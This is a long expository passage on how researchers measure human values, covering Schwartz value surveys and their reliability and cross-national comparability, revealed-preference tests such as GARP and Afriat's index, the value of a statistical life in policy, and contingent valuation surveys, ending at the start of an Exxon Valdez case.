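GESIS recommends centring for comparisons between people because some respondents choose high answers for everything. Centring corrects a distortion if the man is one of them, but it removes a true difference if he really cares about more things than she does. We can't tell which from his answers. A centred score therefore shows how important a value is relative to a person's other values, not how strongly they hold it. Subtracting an average also treats the six answer options as equally spaced, which nobody has shown they are.

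### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence. All 21 portraits describe a person who values something, so a respondent with this habit scores high on every value. The habit also raises the correlations between values that ought to compete, and may explain part of the 0.28 correlation between achievement and benevolence in the German data. Schwartz and colleagues allowed for acquiescence in 2012 by adding to their statistical model a factor that moves all of a person's answers up or down together.

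Centring also removes a uniform shift, but it doesn't correct for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Suppose two people both average 4. One gives benevolence a 5 and power a 3, so her centred scores are +1 and -1. The other gives them a 6 and a 2, which become +2 and -2. They have the same priorities and may feel equally strongly, but the second person appears twice as committed. National averages are distorted in the same way if people in one country avoid extreme answers and people in another favour them. Respondents who shade their answers to look good also distort the scores, because they raise some values and lower others.

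### Two surveys of nations

The European Social Survey has run every two years since 2002. Its national teams draw random samples of people aged 15 and over living in private households, whatever their nationality or language, and aim for a response rate of at least 70 per cent. The teams translate the questions into every first language shared by at least 5 per cent of a country's population. In 2012, 54,673 people in 29 countries took part. The survey leaves out care homes, so it misses many people whose independence is most in question. The data are free to use, and the European Social Survey (2023) reports that researchers had based 4,913 English-language academic publications on them by 2019.

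The survey changed its values questionnaire for its twelfth round, in 2025 and 2026, when it moved from interviews to forms that people fill in themselves. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 items, usually one sentence each, all about "this person" instead of "him" or "her". The old items often combined two ideas. One described a person who wants respect from others and wants people to do what she says, which left no clear answer for somebody who wants respect but not obedience. The new wording solves that problem, but researchers can't directly compare the new scores with the previous two decades of data.

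The World Values Survey covers more of the world. Since 1981, its researchers have given a common questionnaire to nationally representative samples in almost 100 countries, which contain almost 90 per cent of the world's population. For the wave that began in 2017, they worked with the European Values Study, a similar project. The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2021) combines the results.

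Its best-known product is a map of countries by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country scores as traditional if many of its people say that God is very important in their lives, that abortion is never justifiable and that they are very proud of their nation. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression. A country scores towards self-expression if, for example, many of its people trust others, have signed a petition and accept homosexuality. Inglehart's explanation was that people who grow up in physical and economic security are free to care about other things. In the 1970s he had found that Americans and western Europeans born after the Second World War had different values from those born before it.

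Schwartz asks respondents to compare themselves with people who hold a value, while Inglehart and Welzel infer values from a mixture of beliefs, attitudes, feelings and past actions. Whether someone has signed a petition depends partly on her values, but also on whether her government punishes people who sign petitions.

### Consistency, stability and behaviour

If two items measure the same value, people who rate one highly should rate the other highly. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of this internal consistency. It is higher when the items correlate more closely or there are more of them, and it can serve as an estimate of reliability. The table gives alpha for each value in the 2012 data that GESIS analysed, along with the value's correlations with age, frequency of voluntary work and willingness to accept immigrants.

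| Value | Alpha | Age | Voluntary work | Accepting immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.63 | 0.23 | -0.08 | -0.12 |
| Conformity | 0.56 | 0.29 | -0.03 | -0.11 |
| Tradition | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.00 | -0.10 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Universalism | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Self-direction | 0.50 | -0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Stimulation | 0.64 | -0.32 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hedonism | 0.67 | -0.29 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
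| Achievement | 0.72 | -0.27 | -0.01 | 0.04 |
| Power | 0.48 | -0.14 | -0.07 | -0.05 |

Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7, and only achievement reaches it. Tradition has the lowest alpha, at 0.40 overall and 0.15 in Denmark. If its two items have equal variance, an alpha of 0.40 means that they correlate at only 0.25. One item describes a modest person who avoids attention, and the other describes someone who follows the customs of her family or religion. Many people fit only one of these descriptions. Schwartz deliberately chose such different items to cover the full breadth of each value with very few questions. When he and his colleagues separated humility from tradition in 2012 and measured tradition with three items about keeping traditions, the average alpha was 0.83.

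An alpha of 0.40 limits a score's correlation with other measures, such as behaviour, to about 0.63. Low reliability matters less for the average of a thousand people, because random errors largely cancel out, but it makes the questionnaire a poor measure of any one person's values. The new European version has only one item for 18 of the 19 values, so analysts can't calculate alpha for those values. Researchers will have to ask the same people again to find out how reliable the answers are.

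Internal consistency also doesn't show whether people's values last. Studies that follow the same adults over time generally find that the order of their priorities stays much the same, with some shifts after large changes such as migration. Women who become mothers often come to value security and tradition more and openness to change less. The European Social Survey can't detect such shifts in individuals because it interviews different people in each round. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which returns to the same households, added the new questionnaire in 2025 and should eventually be able to detect them.

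In trial interviews for the German panel, several Ukrainian refugees said the war had changed them and asked whether to answer as they had been before it or as they were now. Sommer and colleagues report that the designers added the word "now" to the instructions. This makes the question clearer, but the answers may be less useful for predicting what someone will care about in five years.

The correlations with age fit the circle well. They are highest for tradition, lowest for stimulation, and mostly fall in order between the two. The correlations with voluntary work are also in the directions GESIS predicted, but they are tiny. Benevolence correlates with volunteering at 0.06, so it accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in how often people volunteer. Correcting for the unreliability of the benevolence score raises the correlation only to about 0.07, so unreliability is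 not the main reason it is so low.

A single activity is a hard test of the link between values and behaviour, because a kind person may have no free time, or may spend it looking after her mother. Also, as Oyserman points out, a value influences people only when something brings it to mind. A record of many kind acts over several years might show a much stronger link. But a values survey is a poor way to estimate how many volunteers a hospital will get.

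### Can one country's score be compared with another's?

Suppose Danes average 4.2 on a portrait about following rules and Bulgarians average 4.7. The obvious conclusion is that Bulgarians value rules more. But perhaps the Bulgarian translation sounds milder, so that people who care equally about rules find it easier to say "like me". Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire works in the same way in different groups, and statisticians test for it by writing each answer as an equation:

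answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The intercept is the average answer to the item when the value's strength is zero, and the loading is how much that answer rises when the value is one unit stronger. If the loading is 0.8 in both countries but the intercept is 1.0 in Denmark and 1.5 in Bulgaria, Danes who hold the value at strength 4 will answer 4.2 on average, and Bulgarians who hold it equally strongly will answer 4.7, only because the intercepts differ.

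*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) explains the three levels of invariance that researchers usually test. Configural invariance requires only that the same items go with the same values in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference in the value has the same effect on answers everywhere. Researchers can then compare how a value relates to age in Denmark and in Bulgaria. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and equal averages mean equal values only when this level holds.

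GESIS ran these tests on the 29 countries of the 2012 survey, using a fit index where 1 is perfect. The index was 0.892 when only the grouping of items had to match, slightly below the 0.90 that many statisticians ask for. Requiring equal loadings reduced it to 0.887, a drop within the usual tolerance of 0.01. Requiring equal intercepts as well reduced it to 0.804. GESIS concluded that researchers can compare averages within a country but not between countries, and several earlier studies of the same questionnaire had similar results.

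Centring removes a shift that affects all of a person's answers equally, so it doesn't correct for a mild translation of one portrait, which affects only the answer to that portrait.

Statisticians have looked for less demanding standards. Some accept a comparison if at least two items per value have the same loadings and intercepts in every country, although others doubt that this is enough. A newer method allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between countries, typically by up to about 0.2 either way. Sokolov cites studies in which the 19 values passed this approximate test across countries, and universalism passed it across countries and over time in the European Social Survey. The longer questionnaire for the 19 values also does better than the 21 portraits on the stricter tests. Sommer and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that tests of the new European version would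 have to wait for the data.

### The dispute over the Inglehart–Welzel indices

The political scientists Eduardo Alemán and Dwayne Woods applied such tests to the Inglehart–Welzel indices and doubted that the scores could be compared across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls that he and a colleague also tried to test the self-expression index, but their statistical models never reached a solution, because the countries differed too much.

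Sokolov tested a later index by Welzel, which combines twelve questions about autonomy, equality, choice and having a say into a measure of "emancipative values". In data from more than 300,000 people in 99 countries, the index failed even the configural test, so the twelve questions did not group together in the same way everywhere.

In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), Welzel and Inglehart replied that their critics were using the wrong standard. The critics' tests treat a value as a hidden cause of people's answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. Welzel and Inglehart build their indices more like an economist builds a cost-of-living index, by deciding what belongs in it and adding it up. Rent and food both belong even if their prices move separately. On this view, an index should be judged by how it correlates with other things, such as how democratic a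 country is. They also argued that patterns among national averages are real even when individuals within each country don't show them.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, added that an index can fail the tests because of simple arithmetic. Suppose that in one country the same half of the population accepts both divorce and homosexuality. The two answers then correlate perfectly. In another country, half accept divorce but only 5 per cent accept homosexuality. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, the correlation is only 0.23. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people in the two countries understood the questions differently.

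The critics replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), objecting among other things that Welzel and his colleagues had not given sufficient theoretical reasons for treating values as something researchers put together from parts. Sokolov had already used simulated data to question whether correlations with other variables are a good enough test. He showed that if answers are biased by country, the bias can strengthen the correlations between national averages. For example, if people in rich countries are more willing to tell a stranger that they accept homosexuality, the index will correlate with wealth partly for that reason.

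Welzel and his colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't show that people misunderstood the questions. But it does remove the usual reason for trusting a comparison of averages, and a correlation with wealth or democracy can't provide another if the bias is also correlated with wealth or democracy. The indices are more convincing for large contrasts, such as Sweden and Pakistan, than for deciding which of two neighbouring countries is more tolerant. The same problem arises on a smaller scale within a single country when an official compares people who answered in different languages, or the old with the young.

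### How much of one value for how much of another

Even a perfectly invariant questionnaire would not tell the official with the pain drug how much life expectancy people would give up for pain relief. Two people may both rate security a 6 and self-direction a 4, even though one would accept a slightly higher risk of burglary to be rid of the cameras in her street and the other would accept no extra risk. Their answers are identical because nobody asked them how much of one value they would give up for the other.

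The scores don't show how much of one value a person would give up for more of another. A centred score of +1.0 for benevolence and +0.5 for security does not mean that benevolence counts twice as much, because zero on this scale is only the person's own average. People also rate a value as a whole, whereas most decisions add or remove a certain amount of something. Someone who rates safety a 6 but lives in a quiet village may be unwilling to pay for another police officer, while someone who rates it a 4 but lives in a dangerous part of a city may be willing to pay a lot.

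## Inferring values from choices

Anyone who spends money or time on one thing gives up something else. Choices therefore show how much of one thing a person will give up for another, which values questionnaires leave out. Choices are also harder to fake than questionnaire answers. In *The Formation of Values as a Process in Human Learning*, the economist Kenneth Boulding remarked that if he tells you he values you highly but won't go to the slightest trouble for you, you may reasonably doubt him. Economists have built a theory of what choices can show, and governments use figures derived from choices to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths.

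### From pleasure to purchases

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, which nobody could measure. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto showed that economists could explain demand without these amounts if they knew which of any two baskets of goods a person ranked higher. But other people can't easily check a ranking in someone's head. In "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" (1938), the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting from prices and purchases, which anyone can look up.

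Samuelson's main assumption was that if a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she won't buy the other when she can afford the first. He later named this approach revealed preference. An economist who uses it does not have to ask the shopper anything.

Samuelson aimed to explain demand without psychology. Treating purchases as evidence of what people value is a further step, because it brings back the psychology he had tried to leave out.

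### Testing choices for contradictions

Suppose a woman spends her fruit money on apples and pears. In the first week an apple costs £1 and a pear £2, and she buys one apple and two pears for £5. She could have had two apples and one pear for £4. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for £5, when the first week's basket would have cost £4. Each week she turned down the other basket although it would have left her with £1 to spend on more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of the two baskets can explain both purchases.

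The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to any number of purchases. When someone buys basket A although she could have afforded B, her choice directly reveals a preference for A over B. If she also buys B when she could have afforded C, the two choices reveal a preference for A over C, and such chains can have any length. Her purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever a chain leads from one basket to another, the first basket would have cost at least as much as the last on the day she bought the last.

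Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits them. This means that one can give every possible basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets that contain more of everything, so that the shopper always bought a basket with the highest number she could afford. To find out whether such a function exists, one looks for a utility U for each purchase and a positive number λ, which stands for what an extra pound was worth to her that week. For every pair of purchases i and j, these numbers must satisfy

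U(j) ≤ U(i) + λ(i) × (cost of basket j in week i − cost of basket i in week i)

For the fruit, the difference in cost is 4 − 5 = −1 in both weeks, so the two conditions are U(2) ≤ U(1) − λ(1) and U(1) ≤ U(2) − λ(2). No numbers can satisfy both, because the first condition requires basket 2 to be worse than basket 1 and the second requires the opposite.

Few people pass such an exact test over many decisions, so Afriat proposed an index of how badly they fail. It compares the cost of the rejected basket with a fraction of what the shopper spent. With a fraction of 0.9, the woman's £5 counts as £4.50. The rejected basket, at £4, is still strictly cheaper in both weeks, so the contradiction remains. With 0.8, her £5 counts as £4, neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper, and the contradiction disappears. Her efficiency index is 0.8, the largest fraction at which her choices satisfy GARP.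 Economists often take this to mean that she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

A score of 1 shows that at least one ranking fits everything a person bought, but not that the ranking is sensible or that the person used it. A man who spends all his fruit money on pears because he has never noticed the apples scores 1, since his purchases also fit someone who cares only about pears. The test can also be too easy. If a shopper's income rises so fast that she spends it each week on a basket she could not have afforded before, her choices can't contradict one another.

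Even when the utility numbers fit someone's choices, they form only an ordinal scale. An economist can use them to estimate how many apples she would give up for another pear, but not how much she cares about fruit.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used Afriat's index in an experiment in the Netherlands with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. Each person made 25 decisions online. In every round, participants divided points between two accounts by clicking on a sloping line. The slope set the rate of exchange, so that giving up one point in the first account might add two to the second. The computer then picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, and participants received €0.25 for each point they had put in that account. Participants could satisfy GARP by always splitting their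 points equally, which guaranteed what they would get, or by always putting everything in the account with the better exchange rate, which gave the highest average winnings.

The average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by an average of about 12 per cent to remove a participant's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory version at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954, although they made 50 decisions, and contradictions are more likely to appear when people make more decisions. In the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found that people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than the young. People with less education scored 2.6 points lower than people with more, and women scored 2.4 points lower than men.

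The scores also predicted household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers accounted for earlier income. They concluded that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but the main estimate came from only 517 households, and people who carefully complete a fiddly on-screen exercise may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

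Consistency is also a low standard. Someone who puts every point in the left-hand account scores 1, even though in many rounds that account is more expensive and both are equally likely to pay. To detect such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of each decision to the data, with the two accounts swapped. The average score then fell to 0.733.

A single ranking therefore only roughly describes most people's choices in this exercise. An analyst who uses such choices to estimate people's attitudes to risk will interpret some mistakes as preferences, and more often for the poor, the old and the less educated.

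### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a hospital offers a patient a new pain drug and he turns it down. He may prefer a clear head to less pain. Or he may wrongly believe that the drug is addictive, have missed the page of the leaflet that describes it, or have ticked the wrong box. The hospital's records would look the same in all four cases, but the refusal shows what he values only in the first.

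In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice is evidence of a preference only in combination with an assumption about what the person believed. He gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. Romeo's choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with her, since he didn't know that life with her was still possible. Similarly, a man who carries an umbrella may hate getting wet and think rain unlikely, or he may hardly mind getting wet but be certain that it will rain. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A mother can care more about her daughter's recovery from an illness than about anything she can buy.

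Amartya Sen objected that economists used the word "preference" for several different things. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels sick on learning that a government tortures prisoners, and tries to stop it, acts from sympathy and partly for her own relief. If knowing about the torture makes her feel no worse, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to act, her motive is commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they expect will make them worse off, so their choices may reveal their principles without revealing what is good for them.

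Sen also showed that sensible people can fail tests of consistency. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when two are left. By the usual standard she contradicts herself, because she prefers nothing to an apple and then an apple to nothing. Economists can remove the contradiction by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but to do so they need to know something about manners that they could not learn from the choices alone. If they may redescribe options whenever they like, no behaviour will count as inconsistent. Sen thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning from what people say and underestimated the difficulty of learning from what they do.

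Differences in behaviour can also exaggerate differences in values. Someone who ranks two options almost equally may switch between them after a slight change in price. Boulding suggested that people in socialist and capitalist countries might want much the same things, and that small differences in their circumstances could have led to very different choices. He also complained that economists took preferences as given, when people learn most of what they want from parents, friends, churches and advertisers. A record of purchases doesn't show how people learned to want what they bought.

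### Telling goals from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could work out what people want by observing them. To make the problem easier, they assumed that the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation she could meet, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to divide her behaviour into a goal and a planner, their term for everything that turns the goal into actions, including her biases and mistakes.

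Suppose a woman with back pain always refuses offers of help. She may want independence and pursue it sensibly. But she would behave the same way if she wanted to be looked after and always did the opposite of what would achieve it, if she had no goal and acted from fixed habits, or if her only goal at each moment were to do exactly what she is doing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce that behaviour from that goal. So without assumptions about the planner, even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour can't rule out any goal.

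Scientists often face several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. If p is a planner and R a goal, p(R) is the resulting behaviour. They then defined a perverse planner, −p, which treats every goal as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Give the perverse planner the opposite goal and the two reversals cancel:

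−p(−R) = p(R)

The woman who wants care and always defeats herself therefore behaves exactly like the woman who wants independence and acts sensibly, and the program needed to describe her is only slightly longer. The explanations from habit and from momentary goals are even shorter, because they need little more than a description of what she does. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. A realistic one must also describe human biases in detail, so it will usually be longer, and choosing the simplest explanation would then favour one that nobody believes.

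This could have serious consequences for anyone who acts on the woman's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a related theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some goal for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the one about planners, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume that the language is reasonable. They don't claim that nobody can learn what other people want. People often agree about who is making a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions about goals and errors. For example, people assume that someone who cries out is probably in pain and wants it to stop. But such assumptions have to come from somewhere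 other than the behaviour. An analyst who infers values from choices should therefore publish her assumptions about mistakes, since a colleague with different assumptions could find different values in the same records.

### When a person's choices conflict

Some economists have tried to advise governments without deciding which choices are mistakes. Suppose an employee stays in her firm's pension scheme if she is enrolled automatically, but does not join if she has to fill in a form. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious criterion. One option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. By this test, neither joining the scheme nor staying out is better for her than the other. But if she always rejects a second scheme with higher fees, both are better for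 her than that second scheme.

The criterion never ranks options in a circle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. It can also give a range of values instead of a single price. If a man would pay £8 for a heat pad however it is presented, and up to £15 under the most flattering presentation, its value to him lies somewhere between £8 and £15. To narrow such a range, Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices made under suspect conditions, for instance when other evidence shows that the buyer misunderstood what was on offer. Somebody still has to decide which conditions are suspect, which again requires telling goals from errors.

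Another approach is to estimate what people would choose if they made no mistakes. "Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) studied American purchases of headache remedies. Many shops sell a national brand next to a cheaper store version with the same active ingredient. The average shopper bought the national brand 26 per cent of the time, but pharmacists only 9 per cent. If pharmacists differ from other shoppers only in what they know, their purchases show what everyone would buy with better information. The data can't prove that assumption, and some shoppers may find a familiar box reassuring.

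Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized such corrections in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They argued that economists who remove the errors from people's choices assume that each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, whom psychology prevents from choosing freely. Psychologists have found no such agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, though she knows how both taste and how they affect her weight. Even with better information and perfect reasoning, she might still want whichever was in front, and an economist would then have no hidden preference to recover. In some experiments, people's preferences reverse depending on how they have to report them.

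Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. His reply works best when someone has a fact wrong. A shopper who thinks the expensive tablet contains a stronger drug would probably welcome the correction, and economists can reasonably predict what she would choose if she knew the truth. The cafeteria customer has no false belief to correct. An official who wants to know whether she prefers cake or fruit must decide which counter arrangement to rely on, or report her choice under both.

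### Putting a price on small risks

When governments decide how much to spend on safety, they use a figure based on people's choices, called the value of a statistical life. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) defines it as what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. Despite its name, it is not what anybody would pay to avoid certain death. If 100,000 people will pay an average of $10 each to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they will pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

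Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from purchases such as safer cars and bicycle helmets, and especially from wages. For example, two jobs might differ only in danger, with 1 worker in 10,000 dying in an accident each year in the safer job and 2 in 10,000 in the other. If the more dangerous job pays $1,000 a year more, 10,000 workers who take it receive an extra $10 million a year between them, and on average one more of them dies each year than would in the safer job. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million.

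Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers collect data on thousands of workers and fit an equation such as

annual wage = constant + b × (deaths per 10,000 workers) + effects of education, experience, industry and so on

If b is $1,000, the value of a statistical life is again $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million. But b may be wrong if the equation leaves something out. Workers with scarce skills can often get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which can make danger seem to lower wages. Dangerous jobs may also be unpleasant, and then part of the extra pay compensates for noise or dirt.

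The estimate also depends on what workers believe. If they think the dangerous job adds a risk of only 1 in 20,000, the same $1,000 in extra pay implies a value of $20 million. If they don't know that it adds any risk, the wage gap doesn't measure how they value safety. Some workers also take dangerous jobs because they can't find others, and people who mind danger least are the most likely to take them. When officials apply wage studies to air pollution, they use workers' choices to value the lives of a very different group, mostly older people with heart and lung disease.

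### Why the estimates differ

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, reviewed 277 studies from 49 countries. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives the average value of a statistical life (VSL), in 2022 dollars, as $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $7.1 million for all OECD members. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, also from the OECD, gives a figure of about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries.

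Income explains much of the gap. The OECD recommends adjusting the figure in proportion to national income per person, so a country half as rich as another has a figure half as high. People in poor countries have less money to give up for safety, and the lower figure doesn't mean that they mind dying less. It is a moral question whether a European policy should count a death in Portugal for less than a death in Germany, and the OECD accepts that governments may prefer a single value for a group of countries. It also advises against using different values for men and women or for different ages.

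The estimate also depends on which studies are used. The OECD's 2012 estimate for its members, adjusted for inflation and income growth, was $4.6 million, about two-thirds of the current figure. It came entirely from surveys that asked people what they would pay, a method researchers also need for goods that nobody buys. The current estimate uses newer studies, some based on surveys and others on choices, and the OECD found no significant difference between the results of the two methods. This is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses, but researchers using either one know roughly what result their colleagues expect, which could also make their results similar.

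Publication bias can make such averages too high. Suppose the true value is $4 million and a small study has a standard error of $5 million, meaning its estimates typically miss by about that much. To be statistically significant, its estimate has to be at least roughly twice the standard error, or $10 million. If journals only publish significant results, they will publish this study only when its estimate is at least about two and a half times the true value. A large study with a standard error of $1 million needs an estimate of only about $2 million, so journals will nearly always publish it.

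Imprecise studies therefore tend to report higher values. Statisticians can plot each estimate against its standard error, fit a line and extend it to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles applied corrections of this kind to wage studies in "Are Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Exaggerated?" (2012), which reduced the average by 70 to 80 per cent. A correction that large would reduce a value of $10 million to $2 million to $3 million.

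The economist Kip Viscusi, who had helped bring such figures into American government, replied in 2015 that many of the older studies used poor data on deaths at work. In studies based on a newer and more complete count of fatal accidents, he found higher values after correction, with a range of uncertainty that included the figures American agencies were using. His point about data quality is strong, but the dispute shows that the choice of studies and corrections can change the result severalfold. The OECD gives more weight to precise studies, which reduces the influence of small ones but can't recover unpublished results.

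### American practice in 2026

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. An engineer who expects a new road barrier to prevent two deaths can count $28.4 million as a benefit and compare it with what the barrier costs. The value was $9.1 million in the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013). It has risen by 56 per cent because officials adjust it every year for prices and real incomes, while keeping the 2013 method. The department's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, almost 50 per cent higher than the OECD's estimate for the United States in 2022 dollars.

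The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also put a dollar value on deaths prevented by cleaner air, and these benefits made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. In January 2026, in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA (2026) said it would stop doing this for fine particles and ozone until it had more confidence in its models. It argued that single figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It also objected to using a national average benefit for each ton of pollution, since a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. It added that the effects of low concentrations were uncertain. Most of these doubts are about how many deaths pollution causes rather than the value of preventing a death.

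Hubbell and Krupnick, one of whom led the team that developed the EPA's software for estimating these benefits, reply that the agency had published ranges alongside its single figures for decades and that several scientific panels had approved its methods. They point out that costs are also uncertain, but the agency still expressed them in dollars and gave their uncertainty only a few lines. Viscusi told Newsday that valuing lives saved at zero was "unprecedented".

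According to KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the agency's press secretary said that it still considers health effects and has only stopped giving them a dollar value. But the turbine analysis shows why critics aren't reassured. The EPA estimates that the rule will save industry between $34 million and $87 million over eight years. It gives only tonnage for changes in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, so officials can't subtract those changes from the dollar savings. Uncertainty about the health benefits is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the benefits out of the total has the same effect as setting them to zero.

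The change does not remove the legal duty to control pollution. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that under the Clean Air Act the EPA sets its limits without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars. Presidents since Jimmy Carter have required the economic analyses separately by executive order, and officials use them to compare possible rules and defend the one they choose.

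## Asking what people would pay

Economists can study how workers value safety by looking at the jobs they take, because taking one job means giving up another. But a retired teacher in Ohio who is glad that there are sea otters in Alaska makes no choice that shows how much she values them. She doesn't buy a ticket to see them, and her house costs the same whether they live or die, so an economist who wants to know what they are worth to her has to ask.

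### Values that leave no trace

When oil reaches a coast, much of the loss shows up in records. Fishermen sell fewer fish, hotels lose guests, and what people used to spend on travelling to the beach shows roughly how much a visit was worth to them. Economists call these losses of use value. The teacher's satisfaction that the otters exist is an existence value, also called a passive-use value, and people can have it for places they never intend to visit. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, suggests that they may want later generations to enjoy the place, or may feel a duty of stewardship. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), a panel of experts advising the American government, saw no "behavioral trails" from which to work out such values.

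Donations to wildlife charities can be observed, but they are a misleading measure of how much people value wildlife. If other people pay to protect the otters, the teacher can enjoy knowing that they are safe without giving anything. She might donate nothing and still vote for a tax that made everybody contribute.

A lot of money can depend on whether existence value counts. After a tanker spilled oil in Alaska's Prince William Sound in 1989, one study valued the lost recreation there at about $4 million. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, contrasts this with a survey estimate of about $3 billion, based on existence value. He led that survey and is the best-known defender of its method, contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something that has no market. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the situation the survey describes.

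### From votes to a sum of money

Suppose a government wants to know how much the public values saving a remote moor from being drained. An interviewer first describes the moor, what would be lost, and which similar moors would remain. She then describes a programme that would save it and explains how people would pay, for example through a one-off tax on every household if the programme goes ahead. Finally, she names an amount and asks whether the respondent would vote for or against the programme at that price.

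Each respondent hears one amount, chosen at random. The groups hearing different amounts should therefore be alike in other ways, so any large difference in their votes must come from the price. Earlier surveys often asked people to name the most they would pay. Arrow and Solow's panel advised against this, because people rarely have to put a price on a public good, and anyone who wants to make a point can name a huge sum without having to pay it.

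Here are some invented results from 1,000 people, 250 at each price.

| Tax | Voted yes | Would pay this tax but not the next one up | Adds to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 70% | 10% | £1 |
| £20 | 60% | 20% | £4 |
| £50 | 40% | 20% | £10 |
| £100 | 20% | 20% | £20 |

Sixty per cent would pay £20 but only 40 per cent would pay £50, so about 20 per cent have a limit between the two. A cautious analyst counts them at £20, which adds 0.2 × £20 = £4 to the mean, and counts the 30 per cent who refused to pay £10 at zero. Adding up every group this way gives £35, the lowest mean that fits the votes. The median is the price at which support falls to half, and it lies between £20 and £50. Analysts often fit a smooth curve to the votes to get a single figure.

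The mean depends heavily on the people willing to pay the most, and nobody knows the most they would pay. If the top 20 per cent would each pay £300, the mean is at least £75, but the median does not change. The result of a referendum would depend on the median, while cost-benefit analysis normally uses the mean.

### The Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska, preparing to sue, paid for a national survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months designing it, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003).

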